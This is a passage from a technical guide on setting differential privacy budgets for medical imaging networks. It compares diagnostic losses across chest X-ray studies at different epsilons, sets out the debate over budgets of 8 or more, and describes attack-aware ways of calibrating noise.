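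The check doesn't require a fixed distance from the real images. Let $d_1$ be the distance from the synthetic image to the nearest real one, and $d_l$ the distance to the $l$-th nearest. The image passes if

$$d_l \le (1+r)\,d_1,$$

where the developers choose $l$ and $r$. If several real images are almost equally close, nobody can point to one of them as the source. The researchers report that the check detected over 97% of privacy threats. The images that passed were noticeably less realistic as a group than those that failed.

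A check like this can catch obvious copying, but it measures how similar particular images are, whereas epsilon limits one patient's effect on what the hospital releases. Healthy chest X-rays look alike, so a generator that wasn't trained on a patient's scan may still produce an image close enough to fail a strict check, even though the image reveals nothing about her. The check can also miss a leak. Suppose only one patient in the training set has a rare implant, and the generator draws it in chests that otherwise don't resemble hers. No synthetic image closely matches her scan, but anyone who knows about her implant can guess that she was in the dataset.

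The answer also depends on how the software measures distance. Uschmann and colleagues use a network trained on ordinary photographs because they believe networks trained to recognise patients can miss visibly close copies. Their formula counts images rather than people, and their source collection has about three photographs of each eye. If $l$ is small, a copy of one photograph could pass because the other photographs of the same eye are nearly as close.

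Adding a similarity check to a generator that has an epsilon can weaken the guarantee. The check compares every synthetic image with the real scans, so it doesn't count as post-processing. Suppose the check rejects a certain image only because it resembles one patient's X-ray. The hospital could release that image only if her X-ray was not in the dataset, so an attacker who sees it published learns that she was not in the dataset. If users can request images one at a time, each refusal is a clue that she was in it. A safer approach is to run the check privately on a sample and retrain the generator if it finds copies. The decision to retrain still depends on the real scans, but it reveals much less than thousands of separate refusals.

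## What a smaller budget costs in diagnosis

The noise that protects patients also makes a network worse at reading scans. In the studies below, budgets between 1 and 9 lowered diagnostic scores by between less than one and about 29 percentage points. The loss depends mostly on how many scans the hospital has, how common the finding is, and what data the network was trained on before the hospital's scans.

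### Why noise hurts some networks more than others

In DP-SGD, the noise in the average gradient has a standard deviation of $\sigma C/B$. For a given budget, the rule of thumb for epsilon turns this into

$$\frac{\sigma C}{B} \approx \frac{C\sqrt{T}}{\varepsilon N}.$$

With the same epsilon and number of steps, training on a tenth as many scans requires about ten times the noise. A hospital can reduce the noise by training for fewer steps, but then the network has less time to learn.

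The noise added to each batch can also obscure rare findings. In ChestX-ray14, 782 of the 77,870 training X-rays show pneumonia, so a batch of 128 contains 1.3 of them on average. Clipping limits each scan's gradient to a length of $C$, so together these scans contribute about $1.3C$ at most. In their 2026 study of pretraining, Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues added noise of $1.3C$ in every direction to keep epsilon at 1 or below. Pleural effusion, or fluid around the lungs, appears in 10% of the X-rays, so its signal can reach $13C$, well above the noise. Developers often give rare findings extra weight in training, about 99 times as much for pneumonia here, but clipping limits each scan's influence whatever its weight.

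Berrada and colleagues tested an extreme case with small photographs of animals and vehicles, training networks from scratch at an epsilon of 8. When they removed 90% of the cat photographs, leaving about 500, the network classified about 75% of all images correctly but never labelled one as a cat. When they kept 25% of the cat photographs, the network identified cats about as well as a non-private network of similar overall accuracy. The threshold may be quite different for medical scans.

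A network that starts from random weights has to learn everything through noisy steps, and the budget limits how many it can take. A pretrained network has already learned much of what it needs, so it requires only small adjustments. Training fewer parameters can also help, because DP-SGD adds noise to each one. With 49.5 million parameters, as in the 2026 study, the length of the full noise vector is about 7,000 times the size of the noise in a single parameter.

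### Five starting points, four budgets

The 2026 study used 591,884 chest X-rays from five datasets. For each dataset, the researchers trained networks to recognise pneumonia, pleural effusion, an enlarged heart, partial lung collapse (atelectasis), and X-rays with no finding. They compared five starting points:

- random weights
- ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs
- DINOv3, a network pretrained without labels on about 1.7 billion web images
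- 153,255 labelled chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR
- the same MIMIC-CXR X-rays, but with private pretraining at an epsilon of 7.93

The main measure is AUROC, which is the same as the AUC used for attacks. Here it is the chance that the network gives a higher score to an X-ray with a finding than to one without it. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and a perfect network reaches 100%. The table shows the average over the five findings and five datasets.

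| Starting point | Epsilon at most 1 | At most 3 | At most 6 | At most 9 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 52.1% | 52.4% | 52.8% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| ImageNet | 66.8% | 70.1% | 72.0% | 72.6% | 84.6% |
| DINOv3 | 73.2% | 74.2% | 75.1% | 75.4% | 85.7% |
| Chest X-rays, private | 77.2% | 77.5% | 77.9% | 77.9% | 84.4% |
| Chest X-rays | 82.1% | 82.6% | 82.8% | 83.0% | 87.1% |

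Models with ordinary pretraining on chest X-rays lost 5.1 points when training went from no privacy to an epsilon of at most 1, while models pretrained on ImageNet lost 17.8 points. The gap was widest on VinDr-CXR, which has only 12,000 training X-rays. Models pretrained on chest X-rays lost 3.8 points there, and those pretrained on ImageNet lost 29.1.

Private pretraining, which extends the privacy guarantee to the MIMIC-CXR patients, lowered scores by about another 5 points at every budget. At the strictest budget, it still scored 4.0 points higher than DINOv3 and 10.4 points higher than ImageNet.

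With the best starting point, raising the budget from 1 to 9 gained only 1.0 point on average, about a fifth of the loss caused by private training. The gain ranged from 0.4 on CheXpert to 1.8 on UKA-CXR, a German dataset collected mostly in intensive care. Under the Gaussian formula, the same change raises the worst-case attacker's best accuracy from about 55% to about 82%. On these results, a hospital that can start from a network pretrained on chest X-rays has little diagnostic reason to accept an epsilon of 8 instead of 1.

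After ImageNet pretraining, the larger budget raised the score by 5.8 points, which makes a stronger case for an epsilon of 8. But pretraining on chest X-rays helped more. The network pretrained that way scored over 9 points higher at an epsilon of 1 than the ImageNet network did at 9.

The researchers also tried LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains small additions to them. Here it trained about 2.2 million parameters, including the final layer. For a model pretrained on chest X-rays, LoRA raised the score at an epsilon of at most 1 from 90.5% to 92.5% on VinDr-CXR and from 78.0% to 81.0% on CheXpert. Both results beat ordinary fine-tuning at an epsilon of 9.

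#### How far the flat result generalises

The best starting network had already learned to detect the same five findings from MIMIC-CXR. At the strictest budget, it performed best after one pass through PadChest and two through VinDr-CXR. It may have scored nearly the same with budgets of 1 and 9 partly because it had little left to learn from the new scans. The study doesn't report the network's performance before this training, so we can't tell how much the new scans added. A hospital that wants to detect a disease missing from public datasets couldn't start with a network that had already learned it from those datasets, and might gain more from a larger budget.

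The researchers trained each network only once, so differences of a few tenths of a point between budgets could be due to chance. In private training, they also used half the learning rate for networks that started from either of the two sets of chest X-ray weights, which may explain some of those networks' lead.

To estimate how the networks would perform at a new hospital, the researchers trained them on four datasets and tested them on the fifth. With ordinary chest X-ray pretraining, the average score was 80.3% without privacy and 76.5% at an epsilon of at most 1. Testing on a new dataset lowered the non-private score by 6.8 points, a larger drop than privacy caused when training and testing used the same dataset. Chest X-ray pretraining also lost its advantage when the new dataset was UKA-CXR. At the strictest budget, it scored 66.2% there, compared with 67.4% for ImageNet pretraining.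 MIMIC-CXR comes from emergency patients, so matching the type of scan may not be enough if the patients differ.

### Results from other studies

Two earlier studies found a larger difference between budgets of 1 and 8. In *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models*, Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues (2024) trained one network on an earlier version of UKA-CXR and another to detect pancreatic cancer on abdominal CT scans. The table compares their AUROC with Berrada and colleagues' results on chest X-rays.

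| Study and dataset | No privacy | Epsilon about 8 | Epsilon about 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berrada and colleagues, CheXpert | 90.0% | 89.2% | 86.3% |
| Berrada and colleagues, MIMIC-CXR | 81.1% | 79.5% | 76.4% |
| Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues (2024), UKA-CXR | 89.7% | 87.4% | 85.0% |
| Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues (2024), pancreatic CT | 99.7% | 99.3% | 95.6% |

Berrada and colleagues pretrained only on photographs, yet lost less than 5 points at an epsilon of 1. Starting from photographs therefore need not lead to a loss as large as the 17.8 points that the 2026 study found after ImageNet pretraining. Berrada and colleagues used 14 million photographs, about ten times as many as in the 2026 study's ImageNet collection. They also used batches of 4,096 X-rays instead of 128 and averaged the network's parameters over many steps. Their method took far more computing. Private training on CheXpert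 took up to 42 hours on specialised chips, compared with about one hour without privacy.

The CheXpert test set had only 668 X-rays, so the loss of 0.7 points at an epsilon of 8 could easily be due to chance. The MIMIC-CXR losses of 1.6 points at an epsilon of 8 and 4.7 points at an epsilon of 1 are more reliable because they come from about 32,000 test X-rays.

The 2024 study pretrained its chest X-ray network on MIMIC-CXR without differential privacy. Raising epsilon from 1.06 to 7.89 improved the network's score by 2.4 points, close to the 1.8-point gain in the 2026 study, which used nearly the same X-rays. Even at an epsilon of 0.29, the network scored 83.1%.

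Private training on a small dataset doesn't always reduce performance much. The pancreatic network was trained on 975 scans without pretraining, but lost only 0.4 points at an epsilon of 8, whereas Ziller and colleagues' liver network could hardly find tumours at that budget. Recognising pancreatic cancer in these scans was probably easy, since the non-private network was almost perfect.

The privacy guarantee for the pancreatic scans covers whole patients, but it is weaker than its epsilon suggests. The researchers used a delta of 1 in 1,000. For a single Gaussian release, the same noise would give an epsilon of about 10.5 at a delta of 1 in 100,000. They also calculated the sampling rate by dividing the batch size of 512 by all 1,625 scans, including those kept for validation and testing. If the batches contained about 512 of the 975 training scans, the true epsilon would be higher still.

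#### A review of 74 studies

Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues (2026), in *Differential privacy for medical deep learning*, reviewed 74 studies published up to March 2025. They found that networks generally remained clinically useful at an epsilon near 10, particularly for imaging, but often became much less accurate near 1, with the largest losses on small or varied datasets.

Individual results differ widely. One brain MRI classifier in the review was right 90.1% of the time without privacy, 90% at an epsilon of 10 and 81.6% at 1. A skin photograph classifier's accuracy fell from 69% without privacy to 61% at an epsilon of 10 and about 43% at 3. A tissue image classifier did better at an epsilon of 2.9 (81%) than at 10 (78%). The smaller epsilon adds more noise, which shouldn't normally help, so this result shows that a single experiment can mislead.

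The review describes what researchers have achieved so far, often with small datasets or older methods. It doesn't show that an epsilon of 1 must make a network useless. The chest X-ray results above suggest that good pretraining and careful training can avoid much of the loss. Mohammadi and colleagues also found pretraining consistently effective. They found that many studies omitted delta or training details.

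### Missed findings per 1,000 patients

The 2026 study reports sensitivity, the share of X-rays with a finding that the network flags, and specificity, the share without it that the network leaves unflagged. A drop in sensitivity measures how much more disease the network misses, which a 5-point loss in AUROC does not. At an epsilon of at most 1, sensitivity fell from 81.0% to 77.9% after chest X-ray pretraining and from 78.7% to 66.6% after ImageNet pretraining.

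Suppose a hospital runs one X-ray from each of 1,000 patients through the network, and 100 of those patients have a particular finding. The table assumes that the network's average sensitivity and specificity apply to this finding and that no radiologist corrects its mistakes.

| Starting point and budget | Missed findings | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, no privacy | 19 | 197 |
| Chest X-rays, epsilon at most 1 | 22 | 251 |
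| ImageNet, no privacy | 21 | 221 |
| ImageNet, epsilon at most 1 | 33 | 368 |

With privacy, the network pretrained on chest X-rays misses 3 more findings, and the one pretrained on ImageNet misses 12 more. Both also raise more false alarms, because the researchers chose each network's threshold to balance the two kinds of error. If the hospital raised the threshold of the private chest X-ray network until false alarms fell back to the non-private level of 197, the network would miss about 28 findings, 9 more than without privacy. This estimate assumes that the scores of patients with and without the finding follow bell curves of equal width.

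The same assumptions give a rough estimate of the benefit of a larger budget. With false alarms held at 197, raising epsilon from 1 to 9 would mean about 2 fewer missed findings per 1,000 patients, based on the AUROCs in the 2026 study. Raising it from 1 to 8 would mean 5 or 6 fewer, based on Berrada and colleagues' CheXpert results. If only 1% of patients had the finding, all these numbers of missed findings would be about a tenth as large. They would also be smaller if radiologists read every X-ray themselves and used the network only as a second opinion.

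### Effects by sex, age and other groups

Askari and Golnari cite evidence that, even without added noise, chest X-ray classifiers miss disease more often in female, young, Black and low-income patients. Differential privacy could make this worse, because a small group contributes less to each noisy gradient.

The 2024 study found little sign of this on UKA-CXR. The table shows each group's AUROC without differential privacy and how many points it dropped at two privacy budgets.

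| Group | No privacy | Loss at epsilon 7.89 | Loss at epsilon 1.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 89.5% | 2.3 | 4.8 |
| Women | 90.1% | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| Under 30 | 91.6% | 1.9 | 4.0 |
| 30 to 59 | 91.0% | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| 60 to 69 | 89.7% | 2.5 | 4.8 |
| 70 to 79 | 88.7% | 2.4 | 5.0 |
| 80 and over | 88.2% | 2.7 | 5.2 |

AUROC fell least for patients under 30, although they supplied less than 3% of the training X-rays. The researchers suggest that younger patients' X-rays are easier to read because these patients cooperate better during the scan and have fewer other illnesses. The result is consistent with evidence that classifiers miss more disease in young patients, because AUROC measures how well a network ranks X-rays within a group, while the number of missed cases also depends on where the hospital sets the threshold.

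Difficulty also mattered more than frequency across diagnoses. At an epsilon of 7.89, the network lost 3.8 points on congestion but only 1.6 on fluid around the right lung. The loss had almost no correlation with the number of cases. But even the least common diagnosis appeared in about 6.5% of the test X-rays, so the result is weak evidence about rare diseases.

Results were less reassuring in the small pancreatic dataset, where AUROC fell by 5.5 points for women and 3.3 for men at an epsilon of 1.06. The test set included only 127 women, so the size of this difference is uncertain.

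Berrada and colleagues compared groups by age, sex, race and insurance in MIMIC-CXR, averaging over 20 training runs. At an epsilon of 8, the gaps between each group and the whole population were not systematically larger than without privacy, but the largest gaps grew as epsilon fell from 8 to 0.5. The researchers argue that earlier studies found wider gaps partly because their private networks were much less accurate overall. In a test on photographs, a private network did about as well on its worst category as a non-private network whose training they had stopped early, at a similar overall accuracy. This is good evidence that noise isn't especially unfair when categories are the same size, but it is less reassuring for a hospital that would otherwise use a fully trained non-private network.

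The 2026 study found larger differences by age than by sex. At an epsilon of at most 1, the average gap between men and women was 0.5 to 1.9 points, depending on how the model was pretrained. The gap between the best and worst age groups grew from 3.9 to 4.4 points with ordinary chest X-ray pretraining and from 5.0 to 6.2 with DINOv3, but shrank from 6.6 to 6.2 with ImageNet.

The age gap was smaller after ImageNet pretraining than after chest X-ray pretraining, but the worst-served patients fared worse. Their AUROC fell by 17.7 points to 61.3%, compared with a fall of 5.9 points to 78.2% after chest X-ray pretraining. Networks trained from random weights had the smallest age gap, 3.6 points, because they did little better than guessing for every age group. The worst group's score is therefore more informative than the gap alone. In most of these comparisons, the worst group was patients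 aged 70 or over.

There is little evidence on other groups. Mohammadi and colleagues list five studies that examined fairness under differential privacy, and only one, on chest CT, included race. Several studies in their review reported wider gaps between groups, including one on speech disorders in which performance fell more for some age groups than for others. The 2026 study couldn't examine race because its curated data didn't record it. A hospital can't assume from these averages that a small group of its patients will avoid a large loss, especially if that group also has an unusual mix of diseases.

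## Decide whether a budget of 8 or more is meaningful

The privacy guarantee weakens gradually as epsilon grows, with no mathematical threshold at 8. With Gaussian noise and a delta of 1 in 100,000, the worst-case attacker's best balanced accuracy rises from 80% at an epsilon of 8 to 84% at 10 and 96% at 20. Researchers settled on 8 and 10 largely because networks still worked at those budgets. Privacy experts disagree about how much such a guarantee is worth.

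### How 8 and 10 became usual

In 2011 Cynthia Dwork suggested a far stricter epsilon of about 0.01 or 0.1, or in some cases ln 2 or ln 3 (about 0.7 and 1.1). At ln 3, one person's record can at most triple the probability of any outcome. Blanco-Justicia, Sánchez and colleagues cite this advice in *A Critical Review on the Use (and Misuse) of Differential Privacy* (2022) to show how far machine learning has moved away from it.

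In 2016, Abadi and colleagues trained neural networks within what they called a modest, "single-digit" budget. Earlier work on complex networks had accepted much larger privacy losses. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, their network classified 67% of images correctly at an epsilon of 2 and 73% at 8, compared with 86% without differential privacy. Several widely cited later papers also reported results at or near 8.

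De, Berrada and colleagues (2022) strengthened the habit with *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*. They tested budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8, but most of their headline results were at 8. At a budget of 8 and without extra data, their CIFAR-10 network reached 81.4% accuracy, almost 10 points above the previous record. De and Berrada later used budgets of 1 and 8 for chest X-rays.

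*Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* (Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues, 2026) continues the convention by proposing that everyone report results at epsilons of 1, 3, 5 and 8, including on chest X-rays and retinal photographs. The reason given is that it isn't clear whether 90% accuracy at an epsilon of 1 is better or worse than 95% at 2. That is a good reason to standardise a benchmark, but it doesn't address how much protection a patient needs.

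The limit of 10 has a similar history. Ponomareva and colleagues (2023), in *How to DP-fy ML*, sort budgets into three tiers and advise developers to aim for the lowest they can reach:

| Tier | Epsilon | Formal guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 1 | Strong |
| 2 | Up to 10 | Reasonable for many applications |
| 3 | Above 10 | Weak or none |

They describe an epsilon of 10 as a "currently undocumented but still widely used" goal. They think complex models remain acceptably accurate around 10, but concede that the guarantee might look dubious, since one record could make an outcome 22,026 times as likely. They knew of only one launched model that was trained on private data and had a published guarantee. It predicted the next word for Spanish speakers using Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, and had an epsilon of 8.9.

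These tiers assume that epsilon covers all of a person's data, or that each person contributed only one example. Gboard's 8.9 covered everything on a user's device. A chest X-ray classifier with an epsilon of 8 per image belongs in tier 2 only for patients with one image. For a patient with two images, the group privacy rule gives an epsilon of 16, which is in tier 3. Ponomareva and colleagues say that developers may need other evidence of privacy before releasing a tier 3 model, such as tests against attacks.

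### The critics' case

Critics object to the factor of about 2,981 that an epsilon of 8 allows. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues note that a person who answers a yes-or-no question truthfully 99.97% of the time satisfies this budget, which protects almost nothing. In *The Limits of Differential Privacy*, Domingo-Ferrer, Sánchez and Blanco-Justicia (2020) add that Frank McSherry, a co-inventor of differential privacy, reportedly considered values as high as 14 pointless.

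The label "differential privacy" can mislead when the guarantee is very weak. Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan (2019), in *Differential Privacy in Practice*, warn of "privacy theatre", in which an organisation uses the technique so weakly that it offers little or no protection. They also explain why large epsilons are hard to compare. Suppose someone wants to know how many people in a database floss regularly. One program publishes everyone's name and flossing habits, while another publishes only the exact total. Both have an infinite epsilon, but publishing the names reveals far more. Programs with a very large finite epsilon can differ in the same way. A small epsilon prevents such differences because it hides whether a person's record was in the database at all.

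Dwork and colleagues interviewed 11 people at seven organisations that were using differential privacy in 2016. One organisation had an overall budget of 0.1, which the interviewee called arbitrary. Another was considering a budget of 1, 2 or 4 over a year, and a third had started from an earlier system's value. Only one approach put privacy ahead of usefulness, by working out what an attacker might do and choosing epsilon to prevent it. An organisation may therefore publish an epsilon without having thought carefully about the risk.

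These criticisms are convincing when epsilon is reported without explanation, but less so for DP-SGD, which adds Gaussian noise and leaks much less than the definition of differential privacy alone allows. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues also rely on a loose formula, which limits the attacker's advantage to $e^{\varepsilon} - 1$. At an epsilon of 1, that limit is 172 percentage points, although no advantage can exceed 100.

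Their experiments are a stronger challenge. They trained networks with dropout, which randomly switches off connections during training, and with a penalty that discourages overfitting. On CIFAR-10, the two together cut the membership attacker's advantage from 64 points to 10 and raised accuracy on new images from 67% to 72%. Differential privacy reduced the attacks' success about as much, but even at the weakest budgets, the networks trained with it were less accurate than those trained with a reasonable amount of dropout.

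Dropout is the better choice for a developer who only wants to stop those attacks. But it guarantees no limit on what a stronger attack could do, and the attacks in this test were based on methods from 2017 and 2018, well before LiRA.

### The defenders' case

Damien Desfontaines, in *What's up with all these large privacy budgets?*, imagines a team that wants to publish a model for predicting the length of hospital stays, which needs an epsilon of 42 to be useful. More careful accounting might bring this down to 21 without changing the model. The team might then find that each visit has an epsilon of 7 and that 75% of patients had only one visit. The guarantee for those patients would be 7, even though the limit for everyone is 21. The team could also run realistic attacks to see how far they fall short of the limit.

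If the budget is still high, Desfontaines would compare it with what the organisation would otherwise do. Organisations rarely withhold the data. More often, they use informal methods such as k-anonymity, which makes each record look the same as at least $k-1$ others. Desfontaines prefers a large budget to an infinite one, partly because a large budget is easier to fix. If an attack succeeds, developers can lower epsilon until the formal guarantee stops it. With k-anonymity, an attack that succeeds at a $k$ of 20 may work just as well at 30.

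This argument is convincing if the hospital would have published the model anyway. But a hospital could keep the model on its own servers or share it under contract, and either might expose patients less than a public release at an epsilon of 21. A weak guarantee could even harm patients if it leads the hospital to publish a model it would otherwise have kept private.

Defenders also argue that the stated epsilon overstates how much information actually leaks. Standard accounting assumes that the attacker sees every intermediate version of the network, but a hospital usually releases only the final one. Ponomareva and colleagues cite a 2018 proof that, under certain conditions, hiding the intermediate versions strengthens the guarantee, especially for examples used early in training. They expect better accounting to show that models are more private than their epsilons indicate.

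This may well be right for ordinary attackers, but in the worst case the actual privacy loss can be close to the stated budget. One audit proved an epsilon of at least 6.6 where the stated value was 8.

Ponomareva and colleagues say that some results from language models justify a much larger epsilon, but only if membership attacks are not the main concern. They cite one model that memorised significantly less at an epsilon of a billion, and others from which attackers extracted 15 times less training data at an epsilon of 320. These attackers were trying to recover whole passages of text, which is much harder than detecting membership.

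Ziller and colleagues reason similarly when they call it negligent to train on sensitive data without differential privacy. This is a reasonable argument for adding some noise by default, but it doesn't justify describing a model with an epsilon of a billion as private.

### Cyffers: privacy itself is hard to measure

Cyffers (2025) argues in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* that people blame epsilon for a difficulty that any rigorous measure of privacy would have. People are poor at intuitively judging what data reveals. For example, ZIP code, birth date and sex were enough to single out 87% of respondents to the 1990 US census. People also misjudge probabilities, and many don't recognize that 1 in 10 is the same as 10 in 100. Even a perfect estimate of the risk would not settle whether sharing information is acceptable, because that also depends on who receives it and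 on what terms.

Cyffers compares epsilon with accuracy, which researchers still use even though most people can't say how accurate a classifier must be for a given task. Epsilon also has properties that many alternatives lack. For example, the total epsilon of several releases has a known limit, whereas applying k-anonymity twice to the same data can make someone identifiable.

Epsilon can also be easy to interpret in simple cases. In randomized response, a survey method from 1965, people sometimes give a random answer to a sensitive question, so that no answer proves anything about them. If there are $K$ possible answers, a person gives the true one with probability

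$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{K - 1 + e^{\varepsilon}}$$

and otherwise picks one of the others at random. For a 75% chance of a true answer, $e^{\varepsilon}$ must equal $3(K-1)$.

- With two possible answers, $e^{\varepsilon}$ is 3, so epsilon is about 1.1.
- With 3,790 possible answers, the number of available emoji, $e^{\varepsilon}$ is 11,367, so epsilon is about 9.3.

With 3,790 emoji to choose from and an epsilon of 1.1, the answer would be wrong 99.92% of the time. With about 995 possible answers, an epsilon of 8 gives a 75% chance of a true answer. Cyffers concludes that intuitions from simple questions usually make large epsilons look worse than they are for complex data.

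The two 75% figures represent different levels of privacy. A blind guess is right half the time with two possible answers, but only 0.03% of the time with 3,790. Suppose an attacker already knows that a person's favourite emoji is one of two, each equally likely. At an epsilon of 9.3, the attacker will see the true answer 75% of the time and can then be 99.99% sure of it. At an epsilon of 1.1 with two possible answers, the attacker can never be more than 75% sure. Membership and many diagnoses are yes-or-no questions, so the emoji example is less reassuring about them than about reconstruction of a whole scan.

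#### How a small epsilon can mislead

Cyffers also warns that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target. Governments have lowered unemployment figures by changing whom they count, and researchers can lower epsilon by changing what it covers:

- They can pretrain a network on public data that overlaps with the private data, and leave the pretraining out of the budget.
- They can protect only the labels and treat everything else as public. In medical imaging, that would leave the scans themselves unprotected.
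- They can assume that everyone trusts the central server. If 100 hospitals each add enough noise for an epsilon of 8 against the server, the same noise gives roughly 0.8 against outsiders who see only the combined result.

A small budget can also add up to a large one with repeated use. Apple's first system allowed a budget of 16 per person per day, which could reach 112 in a week. Cyffers therefore cares more about what the budget covers and how long it lasts than about its exact value. If every available method needs a high epsilon, developers can still use one but shouldn't claim a full privacy guarantee. Sometimes no method will help, because the model is meant to learn the information that people want to hide.

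This is good advice, but a hospital can't use it to decide whether 8 is low enough. Cyffers says that only the order of magnitude matters, yet budgets of 1 and 8 are less than one order of magnitude apart and give very different protection. Cyffers also recommends converting more precise guarantees to epsilon and delta for comparison, and accepts a slightly loose conversion. At an epsilon of 8, however, the converted guarantee doesn't show most of the protection that Gaussian noise gives.

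### Is membership inference a serious threat?

Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats*, argue that membership inference is too weak a threat to justify the accuracy that differential privacy costs. In their view, an attack is a real threat only if it meets five conditions:

1. Membership would reveal something sensitive beyond doubt.
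2. The model is not badly overfitted, meaning that its accuracy is at most 10 points higher on training data than on new data.
3. The model is accurate enough that someone might actually deploy it.
4. At least 95% of the people the attack flags are members, even when only 10% of the candidates are.
5. The attack doesn't need too much computing power.

A review of 13 well-known attacks in 61 combinations of attack and dataset found that only 16 combinations met the fourth condition and none met all five. The review advises most developers to prevent overfitting rather than use differential privacy, and notes that even a 1% drop in performance can matter in healthcare.

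Published results are often weak on the fourth condition. One attack detected 7.3% of members with a false positive rate of 0.1%. If half the candidates are members, 99% of the people it flags are members. That share falls to 89% if 10% of the candidates are members, and to 42% if 1% are.

The other conditions are less convincing for medical imaging. None of the image collections was medical, and 24 of the 61 combinations lacked the data needed to judge overfitting. The review considers an attack too computationally demanding if it requires training two or more extra models. That may be realistic for a huge network, but many medical datasets are small, and an attacker can reuse one set of shadow models for thousands of patients.

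The first condition is the weakest. Jebreel and colleagues argue that if a dataset covers only part of the population, a patient can plausibly deny being in it, because someone else might share the details the attacker knows. If it covers everyone, membership is not secret. This makes sense for a table of ages and postcodes, but an X-ray is distinctive enough to identify one person among thousands. Being in the HIV clinic's dataset would also reveal a patient's diagnosis, even though the dataset includes only a small share of people with HIV. An employer or relative who is 89% sure could act without proof.

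The *Nature* audit of seven medical datasets, published three months after the review, supports more caution because its attacks identified some patients with near certainty. The review is probably right that most patients in a large, mixed dataset face little risk from membership inference, but a hospital can't tell from averages which patients are the exceptions.

### Mathematics, attackers and values

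The factor of 2,981 is correct, but it is a poor measure of the protection that Gaussian noise gives. DP-SGD's trade-off curve shows that a patient still has meaningful protection at an epsilon of 8, if the budget covers all of her images and the code matches the proof. At 20, little of that protection remains against the worst-case attacker. A reader also needs to know which method the hospital used. *Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off* (De Fondeville, 2026) describes a program that occasionally publishes one random person's record. Its trade-off curve can suggest that an attacker would do little better than a coin flip, even though the program sometimes exposes someone completely.

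Other disagreements depend on who might attack. Outsiders with only the finished classifier have so far been much less successful than the guarantee allows, while attackers who can choose gradients have come close to its limit. Better experiments could settle some of these disagreements, especially experiments that measure the risk to individual patients from imaging networks trained at epsilons of 1 and 8.

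De Fondeville calls the acceptable level of risk a social and political decision, and experiments cannot settle it. Dwork and colleagues suggest that society might accept weaker protection in the search for a cancer cure. Jebreel and colleagues oppose unnecessary noise because it could harm patients by making a network miss their disease, while Ziller and colleagues call it negligent to leave the noise out, since the network could then reveal patients' scans. Choosing between 1 and 8 means weighing these harms, which often fall on different people.

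## Choose a budget and report it

A hospital could copy an epsilon of 8 from a well-known paper, but the same epsilon can leave patients in another dataset more or less vulnerable, as *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) warns. It is safer to decide how successful an attack may be, calculate the noise from that, and let epsilon come out at the end:

1. Name the release and everyone who can reach it.
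2. Choose the attack that would harm patients most.
3. Estimate how well the attacker could do without the release.
4. Set the highest acceptable risk.
5. Calculate the least noise that keeps the attacker within it, with the patient as the privacy unit.
6. Check that the model is still accurate enough to use.
7. Attack the model, concentrating on the patients most likely to stand out.
8. Report the budget and what it covers.

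Software can do the fifth step in about a minute. The fourth step is a judgement with few precedents. *Big data, differential privacy, and national statistical organisations* (2026) argues that epsilon should be small for medical records and should depend on how much the organisation trusts the users. It adds that the field needs more real examples of budgets set by a rigorous method.

### Calculate the noise from an attack

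Developers usually pick an epsilon between 2 and 10 by convention, find the noise that achieves it, and only then work out what an attacker could do. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2024), in *Attack-Aware Noise Calibration for Differential Privacy*, leave out the choice of epsilon. The developer chooses a false alarm rate $\alpha^*$ and the lowest acceptable rate of missed members $\beta^*$, then looks for the smallest noise multiplier that satisfies

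$$f_\sigma(\alpha^*) \ge \beta^*,$$

where $f_\sigma$ is the trade-off curve at noise level $\sigma$. With $\alpha^*$ at 1% and $\beta^*$ at 98%, for example, an attacker who wrongly flags 1% of outsiders can detect a member at most 2% of the time. More noise means less risk, so the program can try a value, calculate the curve, and move up or down until it finds the smallest one that works. It needs to check only one point on the curve, because an attacker who raises fewer false alarms also misses at least as many members.

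In their experiments, this method needed as little as half the noise of the usual one to limit attacks to the same degree. It needs less noise because it uses the whole curve of epsilon and delta values instead of a single pair.

Kulynych and colleagues advise against capping the attacker's advantage instead, although this would be simpler and can reduce the noise even more, by up to a factor of 3.5 in one simulation. Two procedures with the same advantage can have very different detection rates at low false alarm rates, where a positive result is most convincing. With advantage capped at 50 points, the attacker's detection rate at 10% false alarms could be about 30 points higher than under the usual method. The gap is smaller for Gaussian noise, but there is little reason to accept it when the other target is just as easy to calculate. Kulynych and colleagues leave open which error rates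 data protection law would accept.

### Start from acceptable odds

Pathiraja and Reiter compare the odds that a patient has a disease with and without her record in the data. They start with how much a release may change the ratio between the two. Their example is a study of Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder, with 1,095 participants. About half of them have the disease, compared with about 0.125% of the population. Knowing that a patient took part therefore multiplies the odds that she has the disease by about 800, before anyone publishes a result.

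The organisation then writes down the largest further increase $b$ that it will tolerate, for every possible starting ratio. In the authors' illustration, the release may at most double the ratio for an attacker who learns nothing from participation itself. It may raise the ratio up to fivefold for an attacker who already learns a lot from participation. Each limit converts to a budget by

$$\varepsilon = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln b,$$

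with the half because changing a patient's diagnosis counts as removing one record and adding another. A fivefold increase gives an epsilon of 0.80 and a doubling gives 0.35. The organisation uses the smallest budget on its list, here 0.35. By the same formula, an epsilon of 1 tolerates a 7.4-fold increase, and an epsilon of 8 a factor of almost nine million.

The fivefold allowance looks too generous. Pathiraja and Reiter reason that this attacker already has strong beliefs, but in the Crohn's study those beliefs are strong only about how participants differ from everyone else. The attacker still gives any one participant a 50% chance of being ill. Multiplying those odds by five raises the chance to 83%, while doubling them raises it to 67%. Using the smallest budget avoids the problem here, but an organisation that planned only for the well-informed attacker would miss it.

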